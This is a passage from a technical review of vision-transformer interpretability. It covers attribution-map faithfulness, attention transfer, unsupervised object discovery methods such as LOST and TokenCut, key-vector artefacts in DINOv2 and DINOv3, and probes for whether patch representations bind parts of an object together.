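The settings may be partly responsible. In the August study, each set contained 224 values from an image of 50,176 pixels, or less than half a percent of it. Changing so little may hardly affect any classifier, whichever pixels the test picks. The researchers limit their conclusion to these settings. The two studies share a first author, a range of Faithfulness Correlation scores and many localisation scores, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

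### Why overlap can't measure faithfulness

A map's overlap with the object measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Many papers judge explanations by this overlap because hand-drawn outlines are easy to get. If railway tracks alone lead a network to predict "locomotive", as in the first section's example, a faithful map would be bright on the tracks and score zero for overlap with the train. A map that covered the train perfectly would hide the network's reliance on the tracks, which is the kind of fault someone might want an explanation to reveal.

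Overlap and faithfulness can also favor different maps in real results. In Su and Luo's ImageNet test, the relevance method overlaps the object much less than rollout does but is more faithful. About 91% of the area it marks lies on the object, but that area covers only 22% of the object, perhaps because the classifier needs only a few informative parts. On VOC, raising the temperature in BiCAM from 2 to 3, which spreads attention more evenly, lowers overlap from 0.37 to 0.21 but raises faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.49. Su and Luo chose a temperature of 2, which gives better overlap.

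*HiLRP* reports a more extreme case. A valid relevance map divides up the class score, so its values should add up to that score. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to EfficientViT-B2 without special rules for its unusual layers, the values added up to zero, yet the brightest point fell on the object in 93% of images. A fixed blob in the centre, which ignores the photograph, beat every real method on two overlap measures. An explanation can therefore score well for overlap without describing the network's computation.

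Human judgement has the same weakness. Ayyar and colleagues compare maps with records of where people looked at the buildings, which is a reasonable way to measure plausibility. But a network might identify a colonial church from the sky or the street in front of it, and a map that matched human gaze would then score well despite giving the wrong explanation. A better check is to change the object and the background separately, as Xiao and colleagues did in *Noise or Signal*, and see whether the map predicts which change affects the network's answer.

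### Copying only the attention

Attention patterns can still be very important to a network even if they explain single predictions poorly. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* tests this by giving a new network only the attention patterns of a pretrained one. In one version, the new network uses the pretrained network's weights directly. For each token *i*, a head computes

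$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{pretrained}}\, v_j^{\text{new}}$$

so the pretrained network determines where each token reads from, while the new network learns from scratch what it receives. In the other version, the new network computes its own attention, with an extra loss that trains it to match the pretrained patterns.

Copying or matching the attention patterns was enough for the new network to learn good features and classify images about as well as a fine-tuned pretrained network, though it did worse when the test images differed from the training images. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore comes from how information moves between tokens, which makes it hard to dismiss attention as a by-product of other computations.

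The experiment resembles one by Wiegreffe and Pinter, in which a simple network also did better with attention from a trained model. Both show that trained attention is a useful guide for another network, but not that the patches with the most attention determine the answer for a particular photograph. In attention transfer, the new network learns its own values, so two networks with the same maps can extract different information from the same patches.

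The transferred patterns also include far more than the CLS map. In a ViT-B/16 with 196 patches, each head's attention matrix has 197 rows, and only one belongs to the CLS token. The other 196 describe how the patches attend to the CLS token and to one another, and they could contain information about objects that the CLS row does not. The success of attention transfer is evidence that these patterns are useful as a whole.

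## Is object information in the CLS map or in the relations between patches?

A CLS map uses one row of each head's attention matrix. Several methods introduced since 2021 instead compare an image's patches with one another to find objects. On the original DINO, these comparisons find an object in about two thirds of photographs, while boxes drawn from the CLS map find one in fewer than half. The same comparisons work much worse on DINOv2 and DINOv3, although both models outperform DINO on most other tests. A low score therefore may not mean that a network lacks object information.

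### How CorLoc scores a box

Unsupervised object discovery methods must locate an object in a photograph without learning from labels or outlines. The standard methods draw one box per image, which is correct if its Jaccard score with at least one hand-drawn box is above 0.5. CorLoc, short for correct localisation, is the percentage of images with a correct box. The object discovery scores in earlier sections are also CorLoc scores.

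CorLoc requires a method to find only one object in a photograph, however many there are, but it penalises some boxes that merge neighbouring objects. If two zebras of equal size stand side by side, a box around both fails, because its Jaccard score with either animal's box is at most 0.5. If the second zebra is a foal and the mother's box fills 70% of the joint box, the joint box scores 0.7 against the mother's box and passes.

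### From the CLS map to LOST

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, first measured how well DINO's CLS map localizes objects. They kept the 60% of patches with the most attention, took the largest connected region and drew a box around it. On VOC07, a set of about 5,000 PASCAL photographs, the six heads of ViT-S/16 scored 25.9, 36.2, 32.1, 21.6, 45.8 and 35.5. The researchers used the best head, which was much better than the others, as their baseline. Choosing the head whose box agrees best with the other five heads' boxes did about as well (46.1) and needs no hand-drawn boxes.

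The baseline's threshold puts it at a disadvantage, though. If the kept patches are all connected, the predicted box covers at least 60% of the image, so it can only be correct for an object whose box covers more than 30%. A better threshold might raise the CLS map's score.

Siméoni and colleagues' own method, LOST, ignores the CLS token. It joins each patch's final-layer keys from all heads into one vector and links two patches if the dot product of their vectors isn't negative. The patch with the fewest links is the seed. LOST groups the seed with other patches that have few links and resemble it, and marks every patch that resembles this group on average. It then draws a box around the connected region of marked patches that contains the seed. Adding patches to the seed raised LOST's score from 38.3 to 61.9.

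The choice of vector matters too. LOST scored 50.5 with values instead of keys, and 30.8 with queries. It also scored 30.8 with the products of queries and keys, which the network uses to set attention between patches. This isn't quite a fair test of patch attention, because LOST treats zero as the boundary between similar and dissimilar patches, and zero has no special meaning for attention weights, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of a query's scores. Still, LOST does best when it compares keys with keys, which the network never does. Its results therefore show that an outside algorithm can recover the grouping, but not that the network uses it.

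### TokenCut's graph cut

LOST depends heavily on its first patch. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, replaced the seed with a method that considers all pairs of patches at once. TokenCut works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the final-layer keys of every two patches.
2. Give the pair a link of weight 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise.
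3. Look for the split of the patches into two sets, *A* and *B*, that minimises the normalised cut:

$$\operatorname{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

Here $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between $A$ and $B$, and $C(A,V)$ is the total weight of the links from $A$ to all patches, including those in $A$.

Suppose a picture has three zebra patches and seven grass patches. Patches of the same kind are all linked, and each patch is linked to itself. Two of the zebra patches show legs among the grass, and together they have three links to grass patches. Separating the zebra from the grass cuts these three links. The zebra patches' links total 9 + 3 = 12 and the grass patches' links total 49 + 3 = 52, so the normalised cut is 3/12 + 3/52 = 0.31. Splitting off only the third zebra patch, which has no links to grass, would cut two links, but its normalised cut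 is higher, at 2/3 + 2/61 = 0.70. Dividing by the totals stops the method from cutting off single patches.

Checking every possible split is impossible with hundreds of patches, so TokenCut solves an easier problem in which each patch gets a number instead of a side:

4. Solve $(D - E)\,y = \lambda D\,y$, where *E* is the matrix of link weights and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each patch's total. Take the solution *y* with the second-smallest λ, since the smallest belongs to a useless solution that gives every patch the same number.
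5. Split the patches at the average of *y*.
6. Find the patch with the largest absolute value in *y*. Its side is the foreground, and the box goes around the connected region that contains it.

If *y* could take only two values, it would be 1 on the zebra and −12/52 = −0.23 on the grass. The side with fewer links gets the larger absolute value, which is why step 6 works when the object is small. If the zebra filled seven patches and the grass three, TokenCut would draw its box around the grass. The similarities determine where to cut, but TokenCut chooses which side is the object by assuming that objects in photographs are smaller than their backgrounds.

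The table shows CorLoc for DINO's ViT-S/16 on the two PASCAL sets and on about 20,000 COCO images.

| Method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS map, best head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

TokenCut's result hardly depends on the threshold in step 2. On VOC07 it stays between 67.4 and 68.8 for thresholds from 0 to 0.3.

All three methods use the same final-layer keys. The CLS map compares them with a single vector per head, the CLS query, while TokenCut compares them with each other. Two parts of an object can have similar keys but match the CLS query to different degrees. TokenCut's lead therefore doesn't mean that the network stores object information outside the keys that the CLS map uses.

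### The drop on DINOv2 and DINOv3

*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports that TokenCut scores only 16.2 on VOC07 with DINOv2 and 26.0 with DINOv3. Other researchers also find a drop, but of very different sizes. The next table compares the results above with those in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *DINOv3* (2025), the report that introduced that model.

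| Study | Vectors compared | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlekar and colleagues | Final-layer keys | – | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | Final-layer keys, Base models | 68.7 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| *DINOv3* | Final patch tokens, models of different sizes | 60.1 | 55.6 | 66.1 |

The first two rows are for the same algorithm on the same photographs, so a score of 16.2 can't be due to DINOv2's training alone. Image resolution, model size or details of the code may account for the rest. The third row shows no drop from DINO to DINOv3, though it compares a DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters to a DINO Base model.

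High-norm tokens may explain only part of DINOv2's weakness in object discovery. Registers greatly improved its results with LOST. With TokenCut, Lin and colleagues found that registers raised DINOv2 Large from 46.4 to 58.9 but Base only from 47.7 to 49.0. DINOv3 has registers built in and still scores 42.5.

Lin and colleagues found a more general cause by giving the models white noise, which has no objects or spatial structure. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the final-layer keys formed strong regular patterns, such as smooth waves across the image, when they should have varied randomly from patch to patch. These patterns were largely the same for every noise image. The researchers compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in random shapes. The patterns lie along a few directions of the key vectors. On real photographs, 8% of the directions account for 53% of the variation between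 patches in DINOv2 Base, and 2% account for 65% in DINOv3 Base.

A fixed pattern in the keys can make TokenCut link the wrong patches. Suppose each key has two numbers, the first for what the patch shows and the second for the fixed pattern. A zebra's head has the key (1, 3), its tail (1, −3) and the grass beside the head (−1, 3). The cosine similarity is −0.8 between head and tail and 0.8 between head and grass, so TokenCut links the head to the grass. If we divide the second number by ten, the similarities become 0.83 and −0.83, and TokenCut links the head to the tail.

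The researchers' correction does the same thing to real keys. It measures the pattern's directions on one noise image and shrinks them until the keys vary no more along them than along a typical other direction. This raised TokenCut's score from 47.7 to 65.4 for DINOv2 Base and from 42.5 to 68.1 for DINOv3 Base, almost the level of the original DINO. Shrinking the same number of random directions didn't help. Adding DINOv3's pattern to the original DINO's keys lowered DINO's score to about the level of uncorrected DINOv3.

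The pattern seems to come from training on hidden patches. DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep DINO's crop matching but are also trained to predict the features of patches hidden from the student, which rewards strong predictions about what a patch contains. Lin and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch that differed only in this extra loss. The network with the loss kept a strong pattern in its last layer and was worse at object discovery. Removing the loss from an already trained network weakened the pattern and improved discovery relative to a copy that kept it. These experiments used only small networks, but they are much better evidence about a training objective than a comparison of public models.

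The correction adds no information about objects, since it only rescales some directions and could be undone exactly. A linear classifier that labels the patches of DINOv3 Base scored 51.7 both with and without it. Such a classifier can learn to give the pattern's directions little weight, whereas cosine similarity treats all directions alike. TokenCut's score therefore depends both on whether object information is present and on how much of the variation between patches concerns objects. The same may be true of some label-trained networks. *Spec²R* (2026) improved their patch features and raised TokenCut's score on VOC07 by 14 points for DeiT-III and 30 for FlexiViT, though none of these networks scored higher than DINO.

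The correction also improves the CLS map. When Lin and colleagues recomputed it with the rescaled keys and the original CLS query, the score for boxes drawn from the map rose from 14.4 to 48.8 for DINOv2 Base and from 24.0 to 49.6 for DINOv3 Base. So the pattern that hurt TokenCut's results was also partly responsible for the poor maps. But patch comparisons with the same rescaled keys still score 17 to 19 points higher than the map.

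### Object-DINO: heads from the whole network

TokenCut uses only the keys of the last layer. Rawlekar and colleagues suspected that queries, values and earlier layers also contain useful information about objects. For every head in the network, their method, Object-DINO, computes three maps of the similarities between patches:

$$A_r = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r\,\tilde r^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

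The rows of $\tilde r$ are the patches' queries, keys or values, scaled to length 1, and the temperature τ is 60. The method averages the three maps for each head and flattens the result into a vector. It then sorts all the heads into five clusters by how similarly they group the patches of this image. It keeps the cluster with the most final-layer heads and gives TokenCut the combined similarities of that cluster's heads in place of the similarities between keys.

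On DINOv3, the researchers also tested a version that chose heads only from the last layer.

| Model | Similarities from | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Final-layer keys | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2 | Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3 | Final-layer keys | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3 | Object-DINO, last layer only | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3 | Object-DINO, all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

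On VOC07, choosing among the last layer's heads added 1.5 points, and including other layers added 3.3 more. Across 4,000 COCO images, the chosen cluster seldom included four of DINOv3's twelve final-layer heads but often included heads from layers 8 to 10. In an example photograph, two of those four heads missed parts of a man, and the other two covered much of the background.

Rawlekar and colleagues conclude that object information is spread across the network. But their method doesn't check whether a head follows objects. It keeps heads that resemble the largest group in the last layer, so their finding that such heads are most common in the last layer is partly a result of how they were selected. The CorLoc gains are better evidence because they are measured against hand-drawn boxes. Still, Object-DINO changes the vectors as well as the heads, and combining more heads could reduce noise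 regardless of which heads are chosen. Comparing the result with the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much the selection contributes.

The gains also depend on the low starting scores. When Lin and colleagues compared Object-DINO with their own stronger TokenCut baselines, the VOC07 score changed by −5.0 to +6.0 points across six models. DINOv3 Base rose from 42.5 to 48.5, but DINOv2 Base fell from 47.7 to 46.9. Using earlier layers may therefore help some models, but the effect is much smaller than that of correcting the final-layer keys.

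### From one foreground to several objects

Object-DINO separates foreground from background but doesn't divide the foreground into individual objects, as Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge. TokenCut and LOST have the same limitation. They can put a box around one of two zebras with grass between them, but only because their last step keeps a single connected region. That step uses the positions of the patches on the grid, not their vectors. If the zebras overlap, both methods usually treat them as one.

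CorLoc does little to expose this problem. *Unsupervised Object Localization* (2022) tested FreeSOLO, a trained model that predicts a separate mask for each object, on the same benchmarks. FreeSOLO did best when all its masks were merged into one, which discarded the separation between objects. Siméoni and colleagues' results also show how much harder it is to find every object than to find one. They used LOST's boxes to train a detector that could return several boxes per image, and it reached a CorLoc of 65.7 on VOC07 but only 19.8 out of 100 on a precision measure that takes all the annotated objects into account.

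Slot-based models such as DINOSAUR divide the patches into several groups, each with its own mask and vector. This comes closer to an object-level representation than a graph cut does, but the slots and decoder need their own training, so a good result reflects that training as well as the pretrained network. The slots learn by reconstructing the pretrained network's features, which is easiest when the patches in a group have similar features. A slot may therefore cover a single animal, but it could also cover both zebras if their patches have similar features.

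*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that segmentation models that can outline anything in an image, whatever its class, now isolate objects far better than slots do. It considers the field's original goal effectively met and proposes judging methods by what the isolated objects are useful for, such as classifying an object correctly when its background is misleading. Its own test, OCCAM, isolates the objects with a segmentation model and then selects one to classify, with no further training. This works much like the early masking in the bird experiment. OCCAM reaches near-perfect accuracy on many benchmarks with misleading backgrounds.

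This is a strong argument about how to build a reliable classifier, but it does not show whether a vision transformer groups patches into objects by itself, because a separate model does the grouping. The paper also finds that selecting the right object is still hard. LOST and TokenCut avoid that problem by assuming the object is the region with fewer links.

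## Do patch representations record which patches belong to the same object?

LOST and TokenCut separate an object from its background, but they usually return two overlapping zebras as one region. To find out whether a network distinguishes the animals, we can try to predict from the vectors of two patches whether the patches come from the same zebra. Appearance alone isn't enough to tell, because one zebra's ear looks much more like the other zebra's ear than like its own hoof. A network that grouped patches only by appearance would therefore put the ears together.

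### The case that attention groups by similarity

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that vision transformers group patches with similar visual features. They mainly object to the word "attention", because human attention also depends on goals and feedback, which a feed-forward network lacks. In their account, the dot product of a query and a key measures how compatible two tokens are. Each token then moves towards the tokens most compatible with it, so tokens that start out alike become more alike.

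They tested this with 1,800 drawings of small figures in four rows. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. In each layer, they took the output of the attention step for the patch tokens and treated every feature channel as a map. If a channel averages $A_1$ on one group of figures and $A_2$ on the other, its grouping index is

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

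Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In a ViT-B/16, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The index was also clearly above zero in nearly all layers of the other models.

This is weak evidence that attention groups only by similarity. The index can't be negative, so its mean is above zero even if the two groups differ only by chance. A channel that responds to red will separate red figures from blue ones whether or not attention has grouped anything. In one of the three sets of drawings, every figure fits inside a single patch, so there are no patches of the same object to group.

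In a second experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the channels into one map and checked whether it was highest on an item that stood out from the rest. On grids of 49 shapes with one odd shape, most layers of the ViT-B/16 did worse than chance. On photographs, the maps from nearly all layers of all models were higher on the ordinary items than on the odd one. These maps leave out the CLS token and include the values, so they don't contradict the bright foregrounds in DINO's attention maps. But they suggest that the attention output in the patch tokens is often not highest on the item a person would notice first.

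The formula for attention doesn't restrict it to visual similarity. The score between two patches with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned query and key projections. Training could make this score depend on position or object membership instead of colour. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed $W_Q^\top W_K$ and found that early layers in many networks attend more to similar tokens, and late layers more to dissimilar ones, which can provide context.

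### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues tested for object binding directly. They trained probes to predict, from the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches in a frozen network, whether the patches belong to the same object. They compared several kinds of probe, where σ turns a score into a probability:

$$\text{linear: } \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b) \qquad \text{quadratic: } \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

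$$\text{class-based: } p^\top q, \quad p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_c x + b),\; q = \operatorname{softmax}(W_c y + b)$$

The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, which is too simple for this task. Suppose one number in each patch's vector is +1 on the left zebra and −1 on the right one. For two patches of the same zebra, these numbers add up to 2 or −2, and for patches of different zebras they add up to 0. No single cutoff puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. The quadratic probe can multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for the same zebra and −1 for different ones.

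The class-based probe predicts a category for each patch and then compares the predictions. If it gives each of two patches a 90% probability of "zebra" and 10% of "grass", their score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whether they come from one zebra or two. Li and colleagues also tried a probe that assigns each patch to a numbered object, and a quadratic probe with a diagonal *W*, which can only compare matching entries of the two vectors.

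The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. Each photograph had 1,369 patches, which were sampled 64 at a time, and every pair in a sample was labelled "same object" or "different objects". Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6% of pairs. In DINOv2 Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. The next table gives each network's best layer, with its depth as a fraction of the network.

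| Network | Depth of best layer | Accuracy, % | Errors removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 51 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.82 | 87.5 | 54 |
| DINOv2 Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 64 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 59 |
| ImageNet labels, Large | 0.39 | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP Large | 0.65 | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE Large | 0.13 | 76.3 | 14 |

A baseline that always answers "different" is wrong for 27.4% of pairs, and the last column gives the share of those errors that each probe removes. The networks trained with labels or captions clearly beat MAE here, although they had the worst late CLS maps in *Teaching Matters* and MAE's best heads had matched objects about as well as DINO's.

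The comparison between DINOv2 and the other networks isn't quite fair. Li and colleagues enlarged the photographs for CLIP and ran them through the network in separate 224-pixel crops to give every network the same patch grid, while DINOv2 processed each photograph whole. Attention can't carry information between crops, so patches at opposite ends of a large object may never interact. This could explain part of DINOv2's lead. It is less likely to explain MAE's low score, since the label-trained network also takes 224-pixel inputs.

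Li and colleagues also report that the quadratic probe beats simpler scores based on cosine similarity, dot products or the network's own queries and keys. This would be good evidence against grouping by similarity alone. But the appendix prints all three formulas with a minus sign before the similarity, so more similar patches count as less likely to share an object. If that isn't a misprint, the baselines were much too weak.

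### Two identical cars

For a harder test, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the trained quadratic probe at each layer of DINOv2 Large. In early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as those on a red car and the boat's red hull. In middle layers, it linked mostly patches of the same object. Towards the final layers, it increasingly linked patches across all three cars.

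The trade-off is clearer in a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12 of 24, the probe gave pairs of patches from different cars scores near 0, but in early layers it gave many pairs from the same car scores of only about 0.5. As the scores within each car rose, the scores between the two cars rose too, and by the last layer many of them were close to 1.

At the start, only position can distinguish identical patches. If two patches have the same pixels and position embedding, their queries, attention weights and outputs are also the same. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the network uses position to distinguish objects and discards it later, when it is no longer useful. In support, they found that a linear probe's error in predicting a patch's coordinates rose markedly at layer 21.

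They also made an image with four copies of one car and subtracted the vector of each patch in the first copy from the vectors of the matching patches in the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other copies. We would expect this if each car had its own identity code, but a code for position alone could produce the same clusters, because every patch in a copy is shifted by the same amount from its match in the first.

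The network could therefore have separated the two cars in an earlier layer even if its final-layer CLS map covers both. The tokens that the map draws on may since have become more alike in the features that distinguished one car from the other.

But the merging could come partly from the probe. In ADE20K, category nearly always gives the right answer, so a probe trained there may rely on category wherever it is easy to read, even if the vectors still distinguish individuals. *Objects as Addresses* found late attention heads that keep identical copies apart, so this information is probably not lost completely.

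### Nearness and category as substitutes

A probe can score well on ADE20K without telling apart objects of the same category. When *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed the test, only 1.0% of pairs came from two objects of the same category, so a probe that got all of them wrong would lose one percentage point. On PASCAL VOC photographs with the same kind of pairs, checking whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of 0.948, meaning that a random same-object pair outranked a random different-object pair 94.8% of the time.

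Patches of one object are usually close together, so distance also helps predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Li and colleagues scored 77.16% with a single threshold on distance, slightly better than the probe on MAE. In their appendix, they describe this as the distance between patch embeddings, but they also write that the baseline captures dataset statistics, a description that would better fit distance in the image.

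Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers depend on distance in the image. Singal trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then looked only at pairs from the same object. If the probe recognised whole objects, its score for these pairs should not depend on how far apart the patches are. Instead, the probability that it assigned to "same object" fell with the distance *d*, measured in patches, roughly as

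$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3 Large on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave c ≈ 0.43 and λ ≈ 5.5, so the distance-dependent part halves about every four patches. On ADE20K, the curves for small and large objects nearly coincided, which suggests that the probe does worse on large objects because more of their patches are far apart. It was right on 97.5% of same-object pairs from objects of 2–4 patches and 61.6% of those from objects of at least 64 patches.

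The decline doesn't prove that the probe uses distance itself, because distant parts of an object also tend to look different, as a head and a hoof do. Singal treats the decline as expected and puts more weight on the confusion between objects of the same category. The probe correctly classified two objects as different less often when they shared a category, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap remained when Singal matched pairs by distance (12.6 points) or object size (13.1 points). With a simple threshold on cosine similarity, the gap was only 4.8 and 6.0 points, so the trained probe depended more on category than plain similarity did.

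Singal's results also complicate Li and colleagues' account, in which late layers replace information about individual objects with information about categories. If this were generally true, the same-category gap should have grown in late layers. In DINOv2, it was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest in the last layer, at 4.0. But Singal tested only four layers per network, and Li and colleagues' account rests on a few constructed images, so neither result establishes which layers represent individual identity most strongly.

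### Identical blobs and continuous outlines

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, removed category and appearance as clues. Each of their images contains two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, on a plain background. They trained the quadratic probe to tell whether two patches came from the same blob, and about half of the pairs did.

They also tested the probe on scrambled images to find out whether networks use continuity, the tendency of parts that form one unbroken line to belong together. They either rotated each patch of a blob or shuffled the patches within the blob's original area. Both changes break the outline but keep the patches' pixels and the blob's overall location. They repeated the test with pairs of identical curved lines. The table gives the best layer's accuracy in per cent, using the easier type of scrambling.

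| Network (ViT-B) | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, 16-pixel patches | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| MAE, 16-pixel patches | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet labels, 16-pixel patches | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |

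MAE, which barely beat the baseline on ADE20K, has the highest score on intact blobs. So its patch tokens can contain information that distinguishes individual objects, at least in simple images. Training to reconstruct hidden patches may lead a network to track outlines, while ADE20K mainly tests knowledge of categories. But the studies also differ in network size and image processing, which could contribute to the different results.

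The probe keeps most of its accuracy on scrambled images, probably because patches of one blob are still close together. Accuracy is 6 to 12 points higher for blobs and 9 to 17 points higher for curves when the outline is intact. Some of this difference may arise because the probe was trained only on intact images.

Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch on a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours and measured how much attention the neighbours gave it. They divided this by the attention given to a rotated version of the patch, which has the same pixels but breaks the line of the edge. For some heads, mostly in the first four layers, this ratio peaked when the edge lined up. The same heads tended to score high on curves and on objects in photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. Attention therefore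 responds to more than similarity, even in early layers.

Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each network, this difference was typically larger than for randomly chosen heads. But the main figure shows only the layer with the biggest difference for each network, which exaggerates the effect, just as showing only the best head does. Tartaglini and Lepori call these results positive but somewhat preliminary.

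### Which colour goes with which shape?

Binding can also mean linking an object's features to each other. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a red circle and a blue square, so a list of features can't tell them apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation *Z* reveals about *O*, the list of objects present and absent:

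$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the objects before seeing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss estimates $H(O \mid Z)$. An imperfect probe makes this value look too large, so the method tends to underestimate the information $Z$ carries about the objects.

The test images each contain 18 of 64 possible combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Identifying the objects in an image takes 39.9 bits of information. From the final CLS token of DINOv2 Large, a linear probe recovered 14.3% of this information, a quadratic probe 44.9% and a four-layer neural network 48.5%. The CLS token mostly revealed which colours and shapes were present, but gave only about half of the information about how they were combined. A probe that could select among the final patch tokens recovered 92.2%.

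This is further evidence that a summary token can lack object information that the patches contain. But it doesn't show that the patches of one object are linked to each other. The probe nearly always gave its highest weight to a patch on the object in question, and that patch alone could reveal both colour and shape. In that case, no patch would need to record which others belong to the same object.

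In rendered scenes of simple solids, the share of binding information beyond what the features alone reveal fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as Huang and colleagues lowered the camera and objects hid more of each other. Their probes used the CLS token joined to the average patch token. Singal, by contrast, found that the apparent effect of occlusion on same-object pairs nearly vanished after matching for object size. Lowering the camera also changes how large objects appear, and Huang and colleagues tested combinations of features instead of pairs of patches. On the same measure, DINOv2 Large scored 41.8% for colours and 47.0% for common attributes on Visual Genome, a set of photographs with labelled attributes.

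### Does the network use the signal?

A successful probe shows that information is available, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues compared the probe's same-object scores at one layer with the attention weights in the next. In the image of two cars and a boat, the correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so a straight-line relation with the scores accounts for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. The correlations are too strong to be chance according to a permutation test, but nearness or similar features could raise both the scores and the attention weights without attention using the same-object signal.

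Li and colleagues also altered the signal in DINOv2 Large. At layer 18, they used the probe's matrix *W* to extract a component they call the binding vector from each patch vector, and shuffled these components among the patches of an image. They then retrained linear segmentation heads on the altered network. The segmentation scores measure overlap with the correct masks as a percentage, and a lower DINO loss is better.

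| Binding vectors shuffled | Category segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

Shuffling all the binding vectors lowers the instance segmentation score by 20% of its original value and the category segmentation score by 11%. The larger drop for instances fits the idea that these vectors help separate individual objects, but the drop for categories suggests that they also contain information about what an object is. Shuffling a different component of similar size might lower the scores by a similar amount, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the loss is specific to binding.

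In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues replaced each binding vector with its average over the correct object, which raised the instance score from 35.1 to 37.0. Some improvement is unsurprising because the averaging uses the hand-drawn outlines. They say they don't establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on other tasks.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens didn't change the network's answer. In middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count. A high probe score therefore doesn't identify the layer where the information affects the answer.

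Another concern is that the probe may have enough capacity to learn the task itself, a problem that language-processing researchers have studied for years and that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes testing a probe on artificial labels that the network's vectors don't encode, so that the probe can succeed only by learning them itself. Linear and bilinear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as larger neural probes, but showed a larger gap between their accuracy on the real task and on the control labels. The quadratic probe is bilinear in its two patches, which is reassuring, but for DINOv2 Large, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, it still has more than 500,000 parameters.

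Researchers could adapt the borrowed-map control to images by training the probe with object outlines from other photographs. Any accuracy above 72.6% would then have to come from the patches' positions.

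## Does attention keep two objects of the same kind apart?

A probe that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object can succeed by using category and nearness, without telling individuals apart. *Objects as Addresses*, a November 2026 paper, describes a test in which neither clue helps. The researchers examined attention between patches and left out the CLS map. In most of the networks they tested, a few heads distinguish two zebras much better than the overall similarity of the patch tokens does.

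### A test without category or nearness

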